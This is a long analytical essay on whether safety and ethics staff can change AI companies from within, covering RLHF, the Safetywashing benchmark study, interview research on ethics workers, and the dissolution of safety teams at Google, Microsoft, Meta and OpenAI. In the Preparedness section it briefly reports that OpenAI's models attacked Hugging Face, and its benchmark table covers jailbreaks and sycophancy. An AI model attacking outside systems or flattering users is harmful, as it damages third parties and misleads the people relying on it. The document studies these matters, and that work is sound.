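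Cotton-Barratt replied that the claim of inevitable corruption did not match what he had seen. Neither he nor Elmore offered measurements, and corruption would be difficult to measure, because an employee who comes to think her company is safer than she supposed may have either lost her judgement or learned something. Carlsmith refuses to promise that his views won't move towards his colleagues', because he has no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. As protection, he intends to manage his finances so that he can leave comfortably, and he had already published his main views on AI risk. A commenter on Elmore's post suggested that employees announce in advance which acts by the company would make them reconsider or quit, so that their friends could at least check whether they followed through.

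Drift also weakens the argument that a committed person will do more for safety than whoever the company would otherwise have hired. If her advantage over the runner-up was that she worried more about the risks, and after three years she worries no more than her colleagues do, she has lost that advantage.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Safety researchers can also help the race by succeeding at their work, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example. After its initial training, a language model simply continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer or a list of further questions, because both are common on the internet. To change this, engineers first ask people to compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. If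 answers A and B score *r*ᴀ and *r*ʙ, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ)).

A 2-point lead therefore means that about 88% of people should prefer A. Finally, engineers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

Raters can favour an answer because it refuses to explain how to make a bomb, or because it fixes a spreadsheet as the user asked. Training a model on their choices encourages both kinds of behaviour, and it produced an assistant that people would pay for. 80,000 Hours notes that work done after the initial training does less to speed up the next generation of models directly, but that it makes better products, which attract investment that funds faster progress.

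One reply is that a company that wanted to sell chatbots would have looked for such a method anyway, so safety researchers brought it forward only by the time that search would have taken. Another is that earlier progress may not be entirely harmful. If chips keep accumulating while AI research stands still, a later breakthrough could use all of them at once, and the most dangerous stage would go by faster. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, though it says people disagree sharply about which research does.

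Companies' adoption of RLHF doesn't show that safety staff reformed them, because commercial interest is enough to explain it. If RLHF did speed up the field, that acceleration may be the largest change in direction that safety research has caused so far.

### Safetywashing

Whether RLHF was typical is partly an empirical question. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure how closely results on standard safety tests track a model's general capability. The title is their word for presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. Many of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, supplied the idea.

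Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most, to give each model a single capabilities score. This score captured 70.8% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse. They called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. In the results selected here, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

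| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers that people prefer | LMSYS Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard science questions, used to study how people can supervise stronger models | GPQA | 77.7% |
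| Bias in hiring, loans and similar decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting people's attempts to get round safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks largely tracked general ability, including the tests of human preference, which come closest to what RLHF trains for. A developer could raise its MT-Bench score by training a bigger model and then report better alignment. For calibration, the result depended on the measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, and another, root mean squared calibration error, at 20.1%.

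Ren and colleagues name three sources of safetywashing, none of which requires anyone to lie. People label research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Companies want to look responsible, especially under public pressure. Researchers describe their projects in terms that will please grantmakers.

These figures describe models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, which developers have long since surpassed. Even with newer models, the method couldn't measure how much a particular technique improves one model, because it compares different models. A researcher might make a model more truthful without making it more capable, and TruthfulQA scores could still correlate with general ability across the industry. The study also left out fields without established benchmarks, including research into what happens inside a model.

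The claim that safety work is product work held for roughly half of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues tested, if product work means making models more capable. The claim covers more safety work if product work means anything that helps a company sell its products, including the safeguards that let it release a model.

Published safety research can protect the users of every company's models, but if the research has commercial uses, every company gets those too. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, reports in *career update* that Anthropic publishes safety research because it doesn't think safety should be a competitive advantage, but keeps its methods for training the best models secret. He also advises never trusting a company completely.

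### Lending the company a good name

Safety staff can lend a company legitimacy whatever their research results. The company can point to them when it recruits idealistic engineers or tells lawmakers that strict rules are unnecessary. Carlsmith grants that his joining Anthropic will signal approval, and he wrote his post partly to limit that signal. In it he says that he worries more about misaligned AI than the typical person there and would plausibly push harder for regulation. He was able to publish the post after showing it to Anthropic's communications staff, and he needs the company's approval only for public writing about his work there, though a less prominent employee may not get such terms.

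Elmore thinks the greater harm is that people stay quiet, some because they signed confidentiality agreements and others because they hope for a job at an AI company or have friends at one. Cotton-Barratt thinks similar pressures weigh more on people who want jobs in AI policy. He adds that company researchers can command attention, and that a recent safety paper from Google DeepMind would have had much less effect on public debate if an unaffiliated group had written it. Carlsmith likewise argues that AI companies are well placed to share evidence of danger and support regulation, so some safety work inside them may help bring about outside restraint.

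Amodei's call for a slower pace shows how hard it is to tell candour from marketing. Alberto describes readings ranging from a ploy before Anthropic sells shares to the public to a proposal that falls far short of what is necessary. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the company had already confidentially submitted a draft filing for such a sale. That timing is consistent with either an honest warning or a ploy. Better evidence of candour would be Anthropic giving up something valuable while its rivals did not.

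### Putting numbers on one job

A rough formula for the value of taking a safety job is

value = influence gained − speed-up caused − legitimation.

These need a common unit before they can be subtracted from one another. The unit used here is a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe. Every figure below is invented except one, which comes from an anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours. The adviser estimated that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds 1/6,000 to the field.

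Suppose a woman joins a safety team of 100 for five years, in a post that would otherwise stay empty.

- **Influence gained.** If the team lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points, that is 4,000 millionths, and her equal share is 40.
- **Speed-up caused.** Five years of ordinary AI research by one person would bring powerful systems forward by 60 months ÷ 6,000, or 0.01 months, which is about seven hours. Suppose safety work has a fifth of that effect, and each month lost adds 0.1 points of risk. The cost is 0.002 × 1,000 = 2.
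- **Legitimation.** Suppose a strict law would lower the risk by 5 points, and the team's existence makes the law 1 point less likely to pass. The team's cost is 0.01 × 50,000 = 500, and her share is 5.

A sceptic could reasonably choose other inputs.

| Input | Hopeful | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the team removes | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
| Speed-up, compared with ordinary AI research | one fifth | one half |
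| Risk added by each month lost | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Fall in the chance of a strict law | 1 point | 10 points |
| **Value** | 40 − 2 − 5 = **+33** | 30 − 10 − 50 = **−30** |

The effect on the law determines whether the total is positive or negative. Swapping only that input between the two columns changes the hopeful total to −12 and the sceptical total to +15. Swapping only the influence figures, or only the speed-up figures, changes neither sign. With the other inputs at their hopeful values, the job does net harm once the team makes the law more than 7.6 points less likely, and at their sceptical values the limit is 4 points. Which input is decisive depends on how far apart the two columns' figures are for each one. For someone who thought the team might remove anywhere from 0.05 to 4 points of risk, influence would be just as decisive.

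The small figure for speed-up also obscures a rare but very harmful outcome. She might help invent something like RLHF that brings powerful systems forward by a month. On the hopeful inputs, the harm from that would be 1,000, so a 1 in 30 chance of it would cancel out her entire value, unless the invention also made the models much safer.

Replaceability changes the calculation in a way that neither side tends to mention. If the company would otherwise hire someone with 80% of her influence, who would speed up the race and improve the company's image just as much, only the remaining 20% of her influence counts. Her value is then +8 on the hopeful inputs and +6 on the sceptical ones. The job now looks harmless because the harm happens whether or not she takes it, but 80,000 Hours distrusts this kind of excuse. A famous critic of the industry can't use it, because the company could replace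 her research more easily than her reputation, so most of the improvement in its image would be her own doing.

The formula also leaves out what she would do instead. If a job with an outside evaluator were worth +20, the company job would be the better choice if it were worth +33 and the worse one if it were worth +8. Much of Carlsmith's own uncertainty is about whether he could do more good somewhere else.

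## What interviews with ethics and safety staff have found

The figure for a safety job's influence in that calculation was invented. Interviews can't supply a real one, but they record how people in similar jobs have won and lost arguments inside technology companies. The main studies appeared between 2019 and 2023, before AI companies reached their present size. Participants worked on AI ethics or ordinary software, and they worried about things like biased face recognition and apps that track employees, rather than models that could help someone grow a dangerous virus.

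### Four studies of people who raise concerns

In the late 2010s, after a series of public scandals, large technology companies began giving staff responsibility for ethics. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) call these people "ethics owners" and ask whether they can challenge the industry's core beliefs. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked staff what helped and hindered their work on responsible AI, which mostly means making machine-learning products fair and their makers accountable. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked for gaps between companies' published principles and their daily work. In *It’s about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers more broadly about any ethical concern they had had with a system they were supposed to work on.

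| Study | Interviews | Who took part | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Mostly team leaders, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California | Fieldwork, including meetings of ethics owners |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, in late 2019 | People at 19 organisations whose work directly affected products | A workshop with 13 discussion groups |
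| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mostly current or former ethics staff, plus four people in machine learning generally | About 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars |
| Widder and colleagues | 21 | Software engineers, mostly outside the largest technology companies | A 2022 survey with 115 responses |

### Ethics as product quality

Ali and colleagues heard that product teams mostly welcomed ethics staff and agreed with their aims until a recommendation threatened a launch date. They heard little about open hostility. Product managers controlled the engineers' time, and leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. If a fairness problem came from a bad dataset, ethics staff without a budget had to ask the product team to pay for relabelling it.

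Some staff tried to get round this by not talking about ethics. Kate (the study's name for her) said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and instead told them she could help them make a better product. Some participants in the study by Rakova and colleagues described their work in terms of clicks, new users or the rate at which customers leave. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch costs less than fixing it afterwards.

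Attempts to translate ethical concerns into business terms often fail because harm is harder to measure than revenue. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to help show that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by adding safeguards that slowed users down. He never saw evidence strong enough to show this while he was there. Measurement can also turn ethics into a score to reach. When another participant recommended fairness tests, engineers asked him whether the target was 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer.

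An argument from product quality also can't show that a product shouldn't exist. But several participants told Ali and colleagues about cases where the right remedy was to leave AI out of a feature.

Metcalf and colleagues think the problem goes deeper than a shortage of good measures, because ethics owners work within the industry's beliefs that its talented people know best, that technology can solve social problems, and that markets reward the best solutions. They argue that a checklist fits these beliefs easily, and that a team that has completed one may consider ethics done. As a warning, they cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which NASA's engineers and managers followed sensible procedures and came to treat warning signs as normal. They don't trace any particular failure at a technology company to a checklist.

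But talking in the company's terms can also hide real influence. A researcher in the study by Widder and colleagues worried that a project to identify people from photographs would lead to bias and surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too short-staffed for it and proposed the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person, and they agreed. The company's records would presumably show a decision about resources. An outsider applying the test of influence would attribute the change to commercial interest, although an ethical objection started it.

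### Personal persuasion and reorganisations

Ethics staff had no authority over launches, so they relied on personal relationships. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out who had the most influence on a product team so he could get those people to attend when he presented his results. Ayesha, who had worked at several companies, needed engineers' help but couldn't message them too often or take up too much of their time. This resembles the tempered radicalism that Meyerson and Scully described, except that the companies had hired people to do it.

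Persuasion gives uneven results. Ethics staff spent more effort on teams that cared and sometimes gave up on those that didn't, so a product that badly needed attention might get none. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director, Siva, who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that small teams couldn't audit everything, and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. But academics had criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

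Many people did this work with little support. Of the 26 participants in the study by Rakova and colleagues, 14 worked on it alone and 11 did it outside their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews. Several participants thought colleagues listened to their concerns only because of the participants' seniority.

Ethics workers can also easily lose the relationships they rely on, because technology companies often reorganise teams as projects change. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried. Even if nobody intends it, a reorganisation can mean that the manager who used to take an ethics worker's calls no longer runs the product. An office whose sign-off is required would probably keep its role, but someone who depends on goodwill has to build it again. The evidence here is weaker than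 for launch pressure, because several participants mentioned reorganisations but the most detailed account comes from an intern.

### The cost of pressing harder

Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected that if a serious problem surfaced around a launch, he would be the one to find it and would have to tell people to pull the product, with nothing to protect him. Performance reviews also put ethics staff at a disadvantage, though less visibly, because they reward people for launches and for improving the company's main measures. Many participants thought that people from marginalised groups ran greater risks when they spoke up, and some pointed to Timnit Gebru, the Black computer scientist whose exit from Google made headlines.

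Engineers told Widder and colleagues about anxiety, depression and threats of dismissal. One threw up in the car park before work because of what his employer wanted him to do. Another had a contract that protected him from dismissal, but his director told him his career in the aid sector was pretty much over.

How free people were to object depended partly on money and immigration status. One engineer had received life insurance money after his father's death and no longer needed the salary. Another explained that Indian engineers on American H-1B work visas who lose their jobs must very quickly find another or leave the country. In Hirschman's terms, these engineers can't credibly threaten to leave. Some respondents also found a friendly boss harder to confront, and one said that remote work had weakened his tie to his manager and made it easier to object.

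### Faulty products and objectionable businesses

Widder and colleagues sorted concerns by how much of the employer's purpose they call into question.

| What the engineer objected to | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounding the locations of properties, which could deny people insurance | The client rejected his fix, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit |
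| A whole product | A model to find customers likely to take on debts they couldn't sustain | The engineer left, and thinks the project probably couldn't continue without him |
| The business itself | Payday lending, at a company where the engineer worked on preventing fraud | He saw no point in raising it, since he would be asking the founders to shut down |

The larger concerns were harder to resolve. A filter that blocks dangerous requests resembles the crane repair, because the company wants its product to work as intended. A safety researcher who thinks her company shouldn't train its next model is closer to the man at the payday lender. This difference fits decoupling theory's prediction that a safety department will have more control at level 1 of the five-level scale than at level 4. However, because the engineers volunteered to describe their concerns, the study can't measure how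 much harder larger concerns are to resolve.

Some larger objections succeeded. One engineer refused to work on a rushed update to hospital software that he thought could endanger patients, and told a manager to discipline or fire him. Management reconsidered whether it needed the update. A contract worker heard that his client had cancelled a project after he resigned. But when another respondent turned down a contract on ethical grounds, the company hired someone else, and he wondered afterwards whether he should have accepted it and done the work badly. As in Hirschman's model, the outcome depended heavily on how hard the person was to replace.

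### What helped

Timing mattered even when nobody's formal powers changed. Ethics staff had better experiences when teams consulted them while still deciding what to build, because their suggestions could shape the design. But teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before launching it, when any serious change meant rushed work or a delay.

A required review can make that conversation happen earlier. A few participants told Ali and colleagues that their companies now required an impact assessment at the start of a project. If it identified a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. The product team then has to come to the reviewers, who no longer need to find a friendly manager first. The participants who described such reviews usually liked them, and many others pointed to privacy and security checks as a model. Participants had mixed feelings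 about checklists but thought one could at least alert an expert to a product that needed a closer look.

Senior leaders' support mattered because they could make such a review compulsory, pay for the work and let ethics staff insist on changes. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice president would back her team if it got in the way of a launch. Someone once advised Dave that getting the chief executive to adopt a company-wide target for ethics or fairness would change everything, but nobody in the study described a company where that had happened.

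Staff sometimes created that support themselves. Rakova and colleagues found several companies that set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release. One participant took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and shared them with important colleagues. At a few organisations, employee campaigns made responsible AI a company-wide priority, and funding and required procedures sometimes followed. This is good evidence that insiders can win staff and resources (level 3), although the same study found that companies acted most often because of bad press. Employees used the fear of bad press by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative news organisation ProPublica found out.

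The people who did this work broadly supported legal duties. Metcalf and colleagues report that technology companies already understand legal risk as a constraint, and one research leader told them that people will ignore an ethics process that only gets in their way "because they don't have to". Participants in the study by Ali and colleagues agreed that regulation would make leaders take the work seriously, especially if it came with fines. They also hoped regulation would settle questions like the 80% or 85% target, though some feared crude rules that would fit no company well. These are expectations, and none of the four studies compared the same team before and after a law took effect.

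Clear rules may even reduce internal experts' influence. Rakova and colleagues cite research on corporate privacy by Bamberger and Mulligan, who found that companies relied more on their own privacy professionals when outside expectations were ambiguous. When a duty is vague, internal experts gain authority to interpret it, as long as the company fears the consequences of getting it wrong.

The strongest proposal came from the workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran at a machine-learning conference. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees to board members, to be able to veto AI systems without anyone overriding them. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about responsible AI, and they were discussing an imaginary company.

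### Safety staff at frontier companies

A limited search of the academic literature found no interview study devoted to safety staff at frontier AI companies. The closest recent one is *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Its interviews took place in August and September 2025, and the participants included seven current and four former research scientists at frontier companies. The interviews covered decisions to deploy models and possible regulatory red lines, but focused on whether AI will automate AI research. Researchers studying safety staff's influence would have to ask the staff about particular recommendations and what happened to each.

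Some of the older findings probably apply to these companies more than others do. Ethics staff in 2019 often had no required review and no agreed threshold, while OpenAI now has both for dangerous capabilities. Its safety staff can cite a written rule, whereas Kate had to make her case by talking about better products. They still seem likely to depend on senior leaders, because OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision on releases. Staff who deliver bad news just before a launch will probably still suffer personally for it, since a written framework does little to prevent that.

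### Who agrees to talk

These studies explain how influence works but not how common it is. Participants could say which argument persuaded a manager, but nobody drew a random sample of recommendations and counted how many succeeded. Surveys come a little closer to measuring frequency. Ali and colleagues cite one in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that went unimplemented, which could mean one rejected recommendation in a career or nearly all of them. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 software developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if their job put them in a compromising position. The survey measures regret and willingness to act among developers in general,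 so it provides little evidence of how often safety specialists succeed in changing a decision.

Interviews are also weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise. An ethics worker may believe she persuaded a team to delay a launch without knowing that its manager had already decided to. Widder and colleagues warn that people may remember events with hindsight or describe them in ways that make themselves look good. Interviewing both sides about the same decision would help, but the studies mostly interviewed the people raising concerns. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests some ethics staff were even more isolated than they realised.

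The people who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 conversations, and some participants wanted to check the notes for details that could identify them. Both studies found some participants through others, which builds trust but can leave out people those participants don't know. Anonymity also makes the accounts hard to check, since a reader who doesn't know which company is involved can't compare an account with the company's launch dates.

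It is hard to say which way this biases the findings. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, and former employees may speak more freely than current employees who want a promotion. Confidentiality agreements probably hide some successes. If a safety team persuades a company to abandon a product before announcing it, the team can't reveal that the product existed. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

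## Safety and ethics teams that were dissolved or absorbed

Ethics staff who rely on goodwill can lose it in any reorganisation, and sometimes a reorganisation removes their whole team. Since 2020, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have each closed or split up a team that looked for harm in the company's own technology, or removed that team's leaders. The companies usually said that other teams would continue the work.

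These cases are relevant to reform from within because a team that leaders can easily close has little influence over the company's direction. But a closure is ambiguous evidence about the team's influence, since leaders might close a team because it achieved nothing or because it had begun to get in the way.

| Team | Task | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | Research on bias and other harms of AI | Small | Lost both its leaders and came under a new executive in 2020–21 |
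| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Applying the company's AI principles to product design | About 30 at its peak | Microsoft laid off the last members in March 2023 |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Looking for possible harms in products | About two dozen | Meta split it up in September 2022 |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Making AI systems fairer and safer | Not public | Most members moved to a product team in November 2023 |
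| OpenAI, Superalignment | Research on controlling AI far more capable than people | Not public | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Advice on whether the company and the world were ready for powerful AI | Not public | OpenAI divided it among other teams in October 2024 |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission | Six or seven | OpenAI moved its members elsewhere by February 2026 |
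| OpenAI, Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks and planning safeguards | Not public | OpenAI denies a report that it closed the team in July 2026 |

No public record shows that any of them could veto a release.

### Ethics teams at Google, Microsoft and Meta

Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team. They helped invent the model card, a short document that explains what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Many AI developers now publish them. A model card takes little work and doesn't require a company to change its plans, but the team's most famous dispute was over a paper on the risks of the big language models that Google was building.

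In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for staying, and her employment ended in early December. Google said the paper fell below its standards and that it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who had been searching her email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its security rules by moving files out of the company. The day before firing her, Google had put another executive, Marian Croak, in charge of its responsible AI work, and it later promised to hire more researchers. The group's headcount would therefore have grown in a period when it lost its two most prominent critics.

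Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* suggests that firing people may have been Google's only way to settle a conflict over goals because it was already a mature company, whereas start-ups do listen to outspoken researchers, but only for a time.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the rules, and a separate Ethics and Society team showed engineers how to apply them. The team also warned that an image generator planned for Bing could take work from artists whose style it copied. Microsoft said it changed the tool in response, but according to press reports, it had not adopted the team's main proposals, such as blocking the names of living artists, when the tool first launched.

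In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of its ethics and society team into product groups, leaving about seven people. An executive told the team that senior leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly, and that the team was evolving rather than disappearing. Five months later the company laid off the seven as part of 10,000 job cuts. Microsoft said it had been adding people to responsible AI work for years, both in product teams and its central office.

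Microsoft kept the office that wrote the policy and cut the group that connected the policy to products. This is close to what decoupling would look like, so the closure may fit Meyer and Rowan's theory, even though the theory predicts that a company will keep a safety department for the sake of appearances.

Meta's two teams left less of a public record. When the company split up Responsible Innovation, it said most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, but it did not guarantee them jobs. Meta had already cut its Responsible AI team before November 2023, when it moved most of the remaining members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. It said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. Former staff said the team had little independence and had to negotiate at length before it could act. Outsiders have no record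 of what either team recommended, so they cannot tell whether the teams were still restraining Meta's products or were already being ignored.

### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The team gave itself four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than humans. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over the four years.

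OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. The Next Web, like many accounts, calls this 20% of the company's computing power, but the promised amount was fixed, so its share shrank as OpenAI grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date, it owed the team 20 units in total, which would be only 4% of the company's holdings if they later reached 500.

Interconnects argues that OpenAI could no longer keep the pledge once it needed far more capital and faced stronger competitors. That would better explain the failure of a pledge of 20% of all chips, including future purchases, than the failure of a pledge of a fixed amount, which should have become easier to spare as OpenAI bought more chips. The pledge would have been hardest to keep in its first year, when the chips it covered were still a large share of OpenAI's total.

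The team apparently didn't get the chips even then. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and people who knew its work told reporters that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests and that it never received close to the promised amount. OpenAI's leaders controlled the chips, and the team had no way to make them keep the promise. Safety staff had won a promise of a specific amount at level 3 of the five-level scale (staff and computing power), but they did not get the resources.

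The team did produce research, including an experiment on whether a weak supervisor could train a stronger model. They had a model about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, label a set of language tasks, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those error-filled labels. With an adjustment that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answers when they differed from the labels, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5, far above its supervisor but below its own best. The experiment gave researchers a way to study a problem they expect to face with future systems, but no public evidence links it to a change in what OpenAI released or trained.

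Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive six months earlier, so he had other reasons to go. Leike explained his decision publicly. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his charge that safety had "taken a backseat". He had disagreed with the leadership for some time about the company's priorities, and he thought OpenAI should put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generation of models. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research.

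Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), and that about 16 remained by August. He described people "individually giving up" rather than an organised walkout. If he was right, nearly half had left, which makes it unlikely that the work had simply moved to other teams. However, he was a critic counting from outside, and his figures don't show how many replacements OpenAI had hired.

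### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

When Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024, the company divided the AGI Readiness team he led among other teams. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, that the world wasn't either, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. In his earlier policy work at the company, he had set up its programme for outside experts to probe models and had pushed for its first system cards, the reports on testing that it publishes with major models. These changes are modest, but they are the clearest case in this section of a team's work continuing after the team was absorbed.

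Mission Alignment had a different job, which OpenAI described, in a statement quoted by Data Phoenix, as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission. Altman announced the team in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees moved to other teams, though Data Phoenix puts the number at six or seven. According to dev.ua, OpenAI said this work now runs through the whole organisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left OpenAI by August 2026.

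The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment and puts both in "a pattern of disbandments". Despite the similar names, Superalignment ran experiments on controlling advanced models, while Mission Alignment explained the company's purpose, so closing Mission Alignment did not end a research programme. It may have removed people who could ask whether a decision suited the mission, but OpenAI did not describe them as having any power to act on the answer.

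### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team had a much more practical job. According to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026), OpenAI created it in October 2023 to study the risks of its most advanced models, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, and models that copy or adapt themselves. The team also helped write the company's rules for testing and monitoring.

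The preparedness team's leadership was unstable well before the dispute. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reported that the company had reassigned Aleksander Mądry within about a year of his setting up the team. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* adds that he moved to AI reasoning and that other researchers left the team soon afterwards. In February 2026 Altman hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the well-paid post of head of preparedness, and said the two of them would make the changes needed "across our entire company".

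A larger reorganisation came in July. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, who wrote that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

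In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Other outlets repeated the story, and OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report as of 18 August. Much of OpenAI's organisation chart is not in dispute.

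| Agreed | Contested | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Separate leaders handle biological and cyber risks | Whether a Preparedness team still exists | How many people do the work, and how many did before |
| Scandinaro no longer heads preparedness but still works at OpenAI | Whether his move was the only change | Who took over his duties |
| OpenAI still does preparedness work | Whether the change weakens oversight | Who combines the findings on different risks |

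Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) gives the narrowest version of events, in which the only change to the team was that Scandinaro left the top post. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* relays the broader version, in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", and an unnamed source described growing anxiety that the company wasn't paying enough attention. Brockman's words fit a plan to merge safety into research better than a single change of manager. But he may have been talking about the whole July reorganisation, in which case his words don't contradict the denial.

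The two sides may be describing nearly the same arrangement. OpenAI still has a team in the sense of people who do related work under one senior manager, because the leaders for each risk report to Jain, but it may not have one with its own head, budget and shared plan. In its denial, the company did not name anyone who had taken over the head of preparedness's decisions about thresholds and safeguards. Jain could make them herself, though she also runs the rest of safety.

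One event supports OpenAI's claim that the work continued. On 7 August, about a week after the reported closure, the company found that Astra might be a Critical model, so somebody was still applying the rules to a model of great commercial value. However, the relevant tests may have begun before the reorganisation, and the Hugging Face attack had made it much riskier to ignore such a finding.

My own reading of the table's gaps would be speculation, but the agreed facts are enough for some concern.

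Two heads of preparedness moved to other jobs within about a year of starting. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July. One of its sources saw the wider executive departures as an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. Even if the source is right, new managers have to learn which warnings their predecessors gave and which the company acted on.

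### Meta's Virtue AI hires

In June 2026 Meta hired the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tested AI systems for weaknesses and built safeguards for them. Meta let the group go about four months later. Company spokesperson Andy Stone confirmed this on the record and attributed it to clashing work styles (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). He said Meta's AI division remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

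According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, two of the group's founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the division, and the third, Sanmi Koyejo, to the head of Meta's fundamental research laboratory. Access to executives evidently didn't protect them. Neither side has said publicly what the group recommended, so the clash could have been about a safety finding or an ordinary matter such as who approved whose code.

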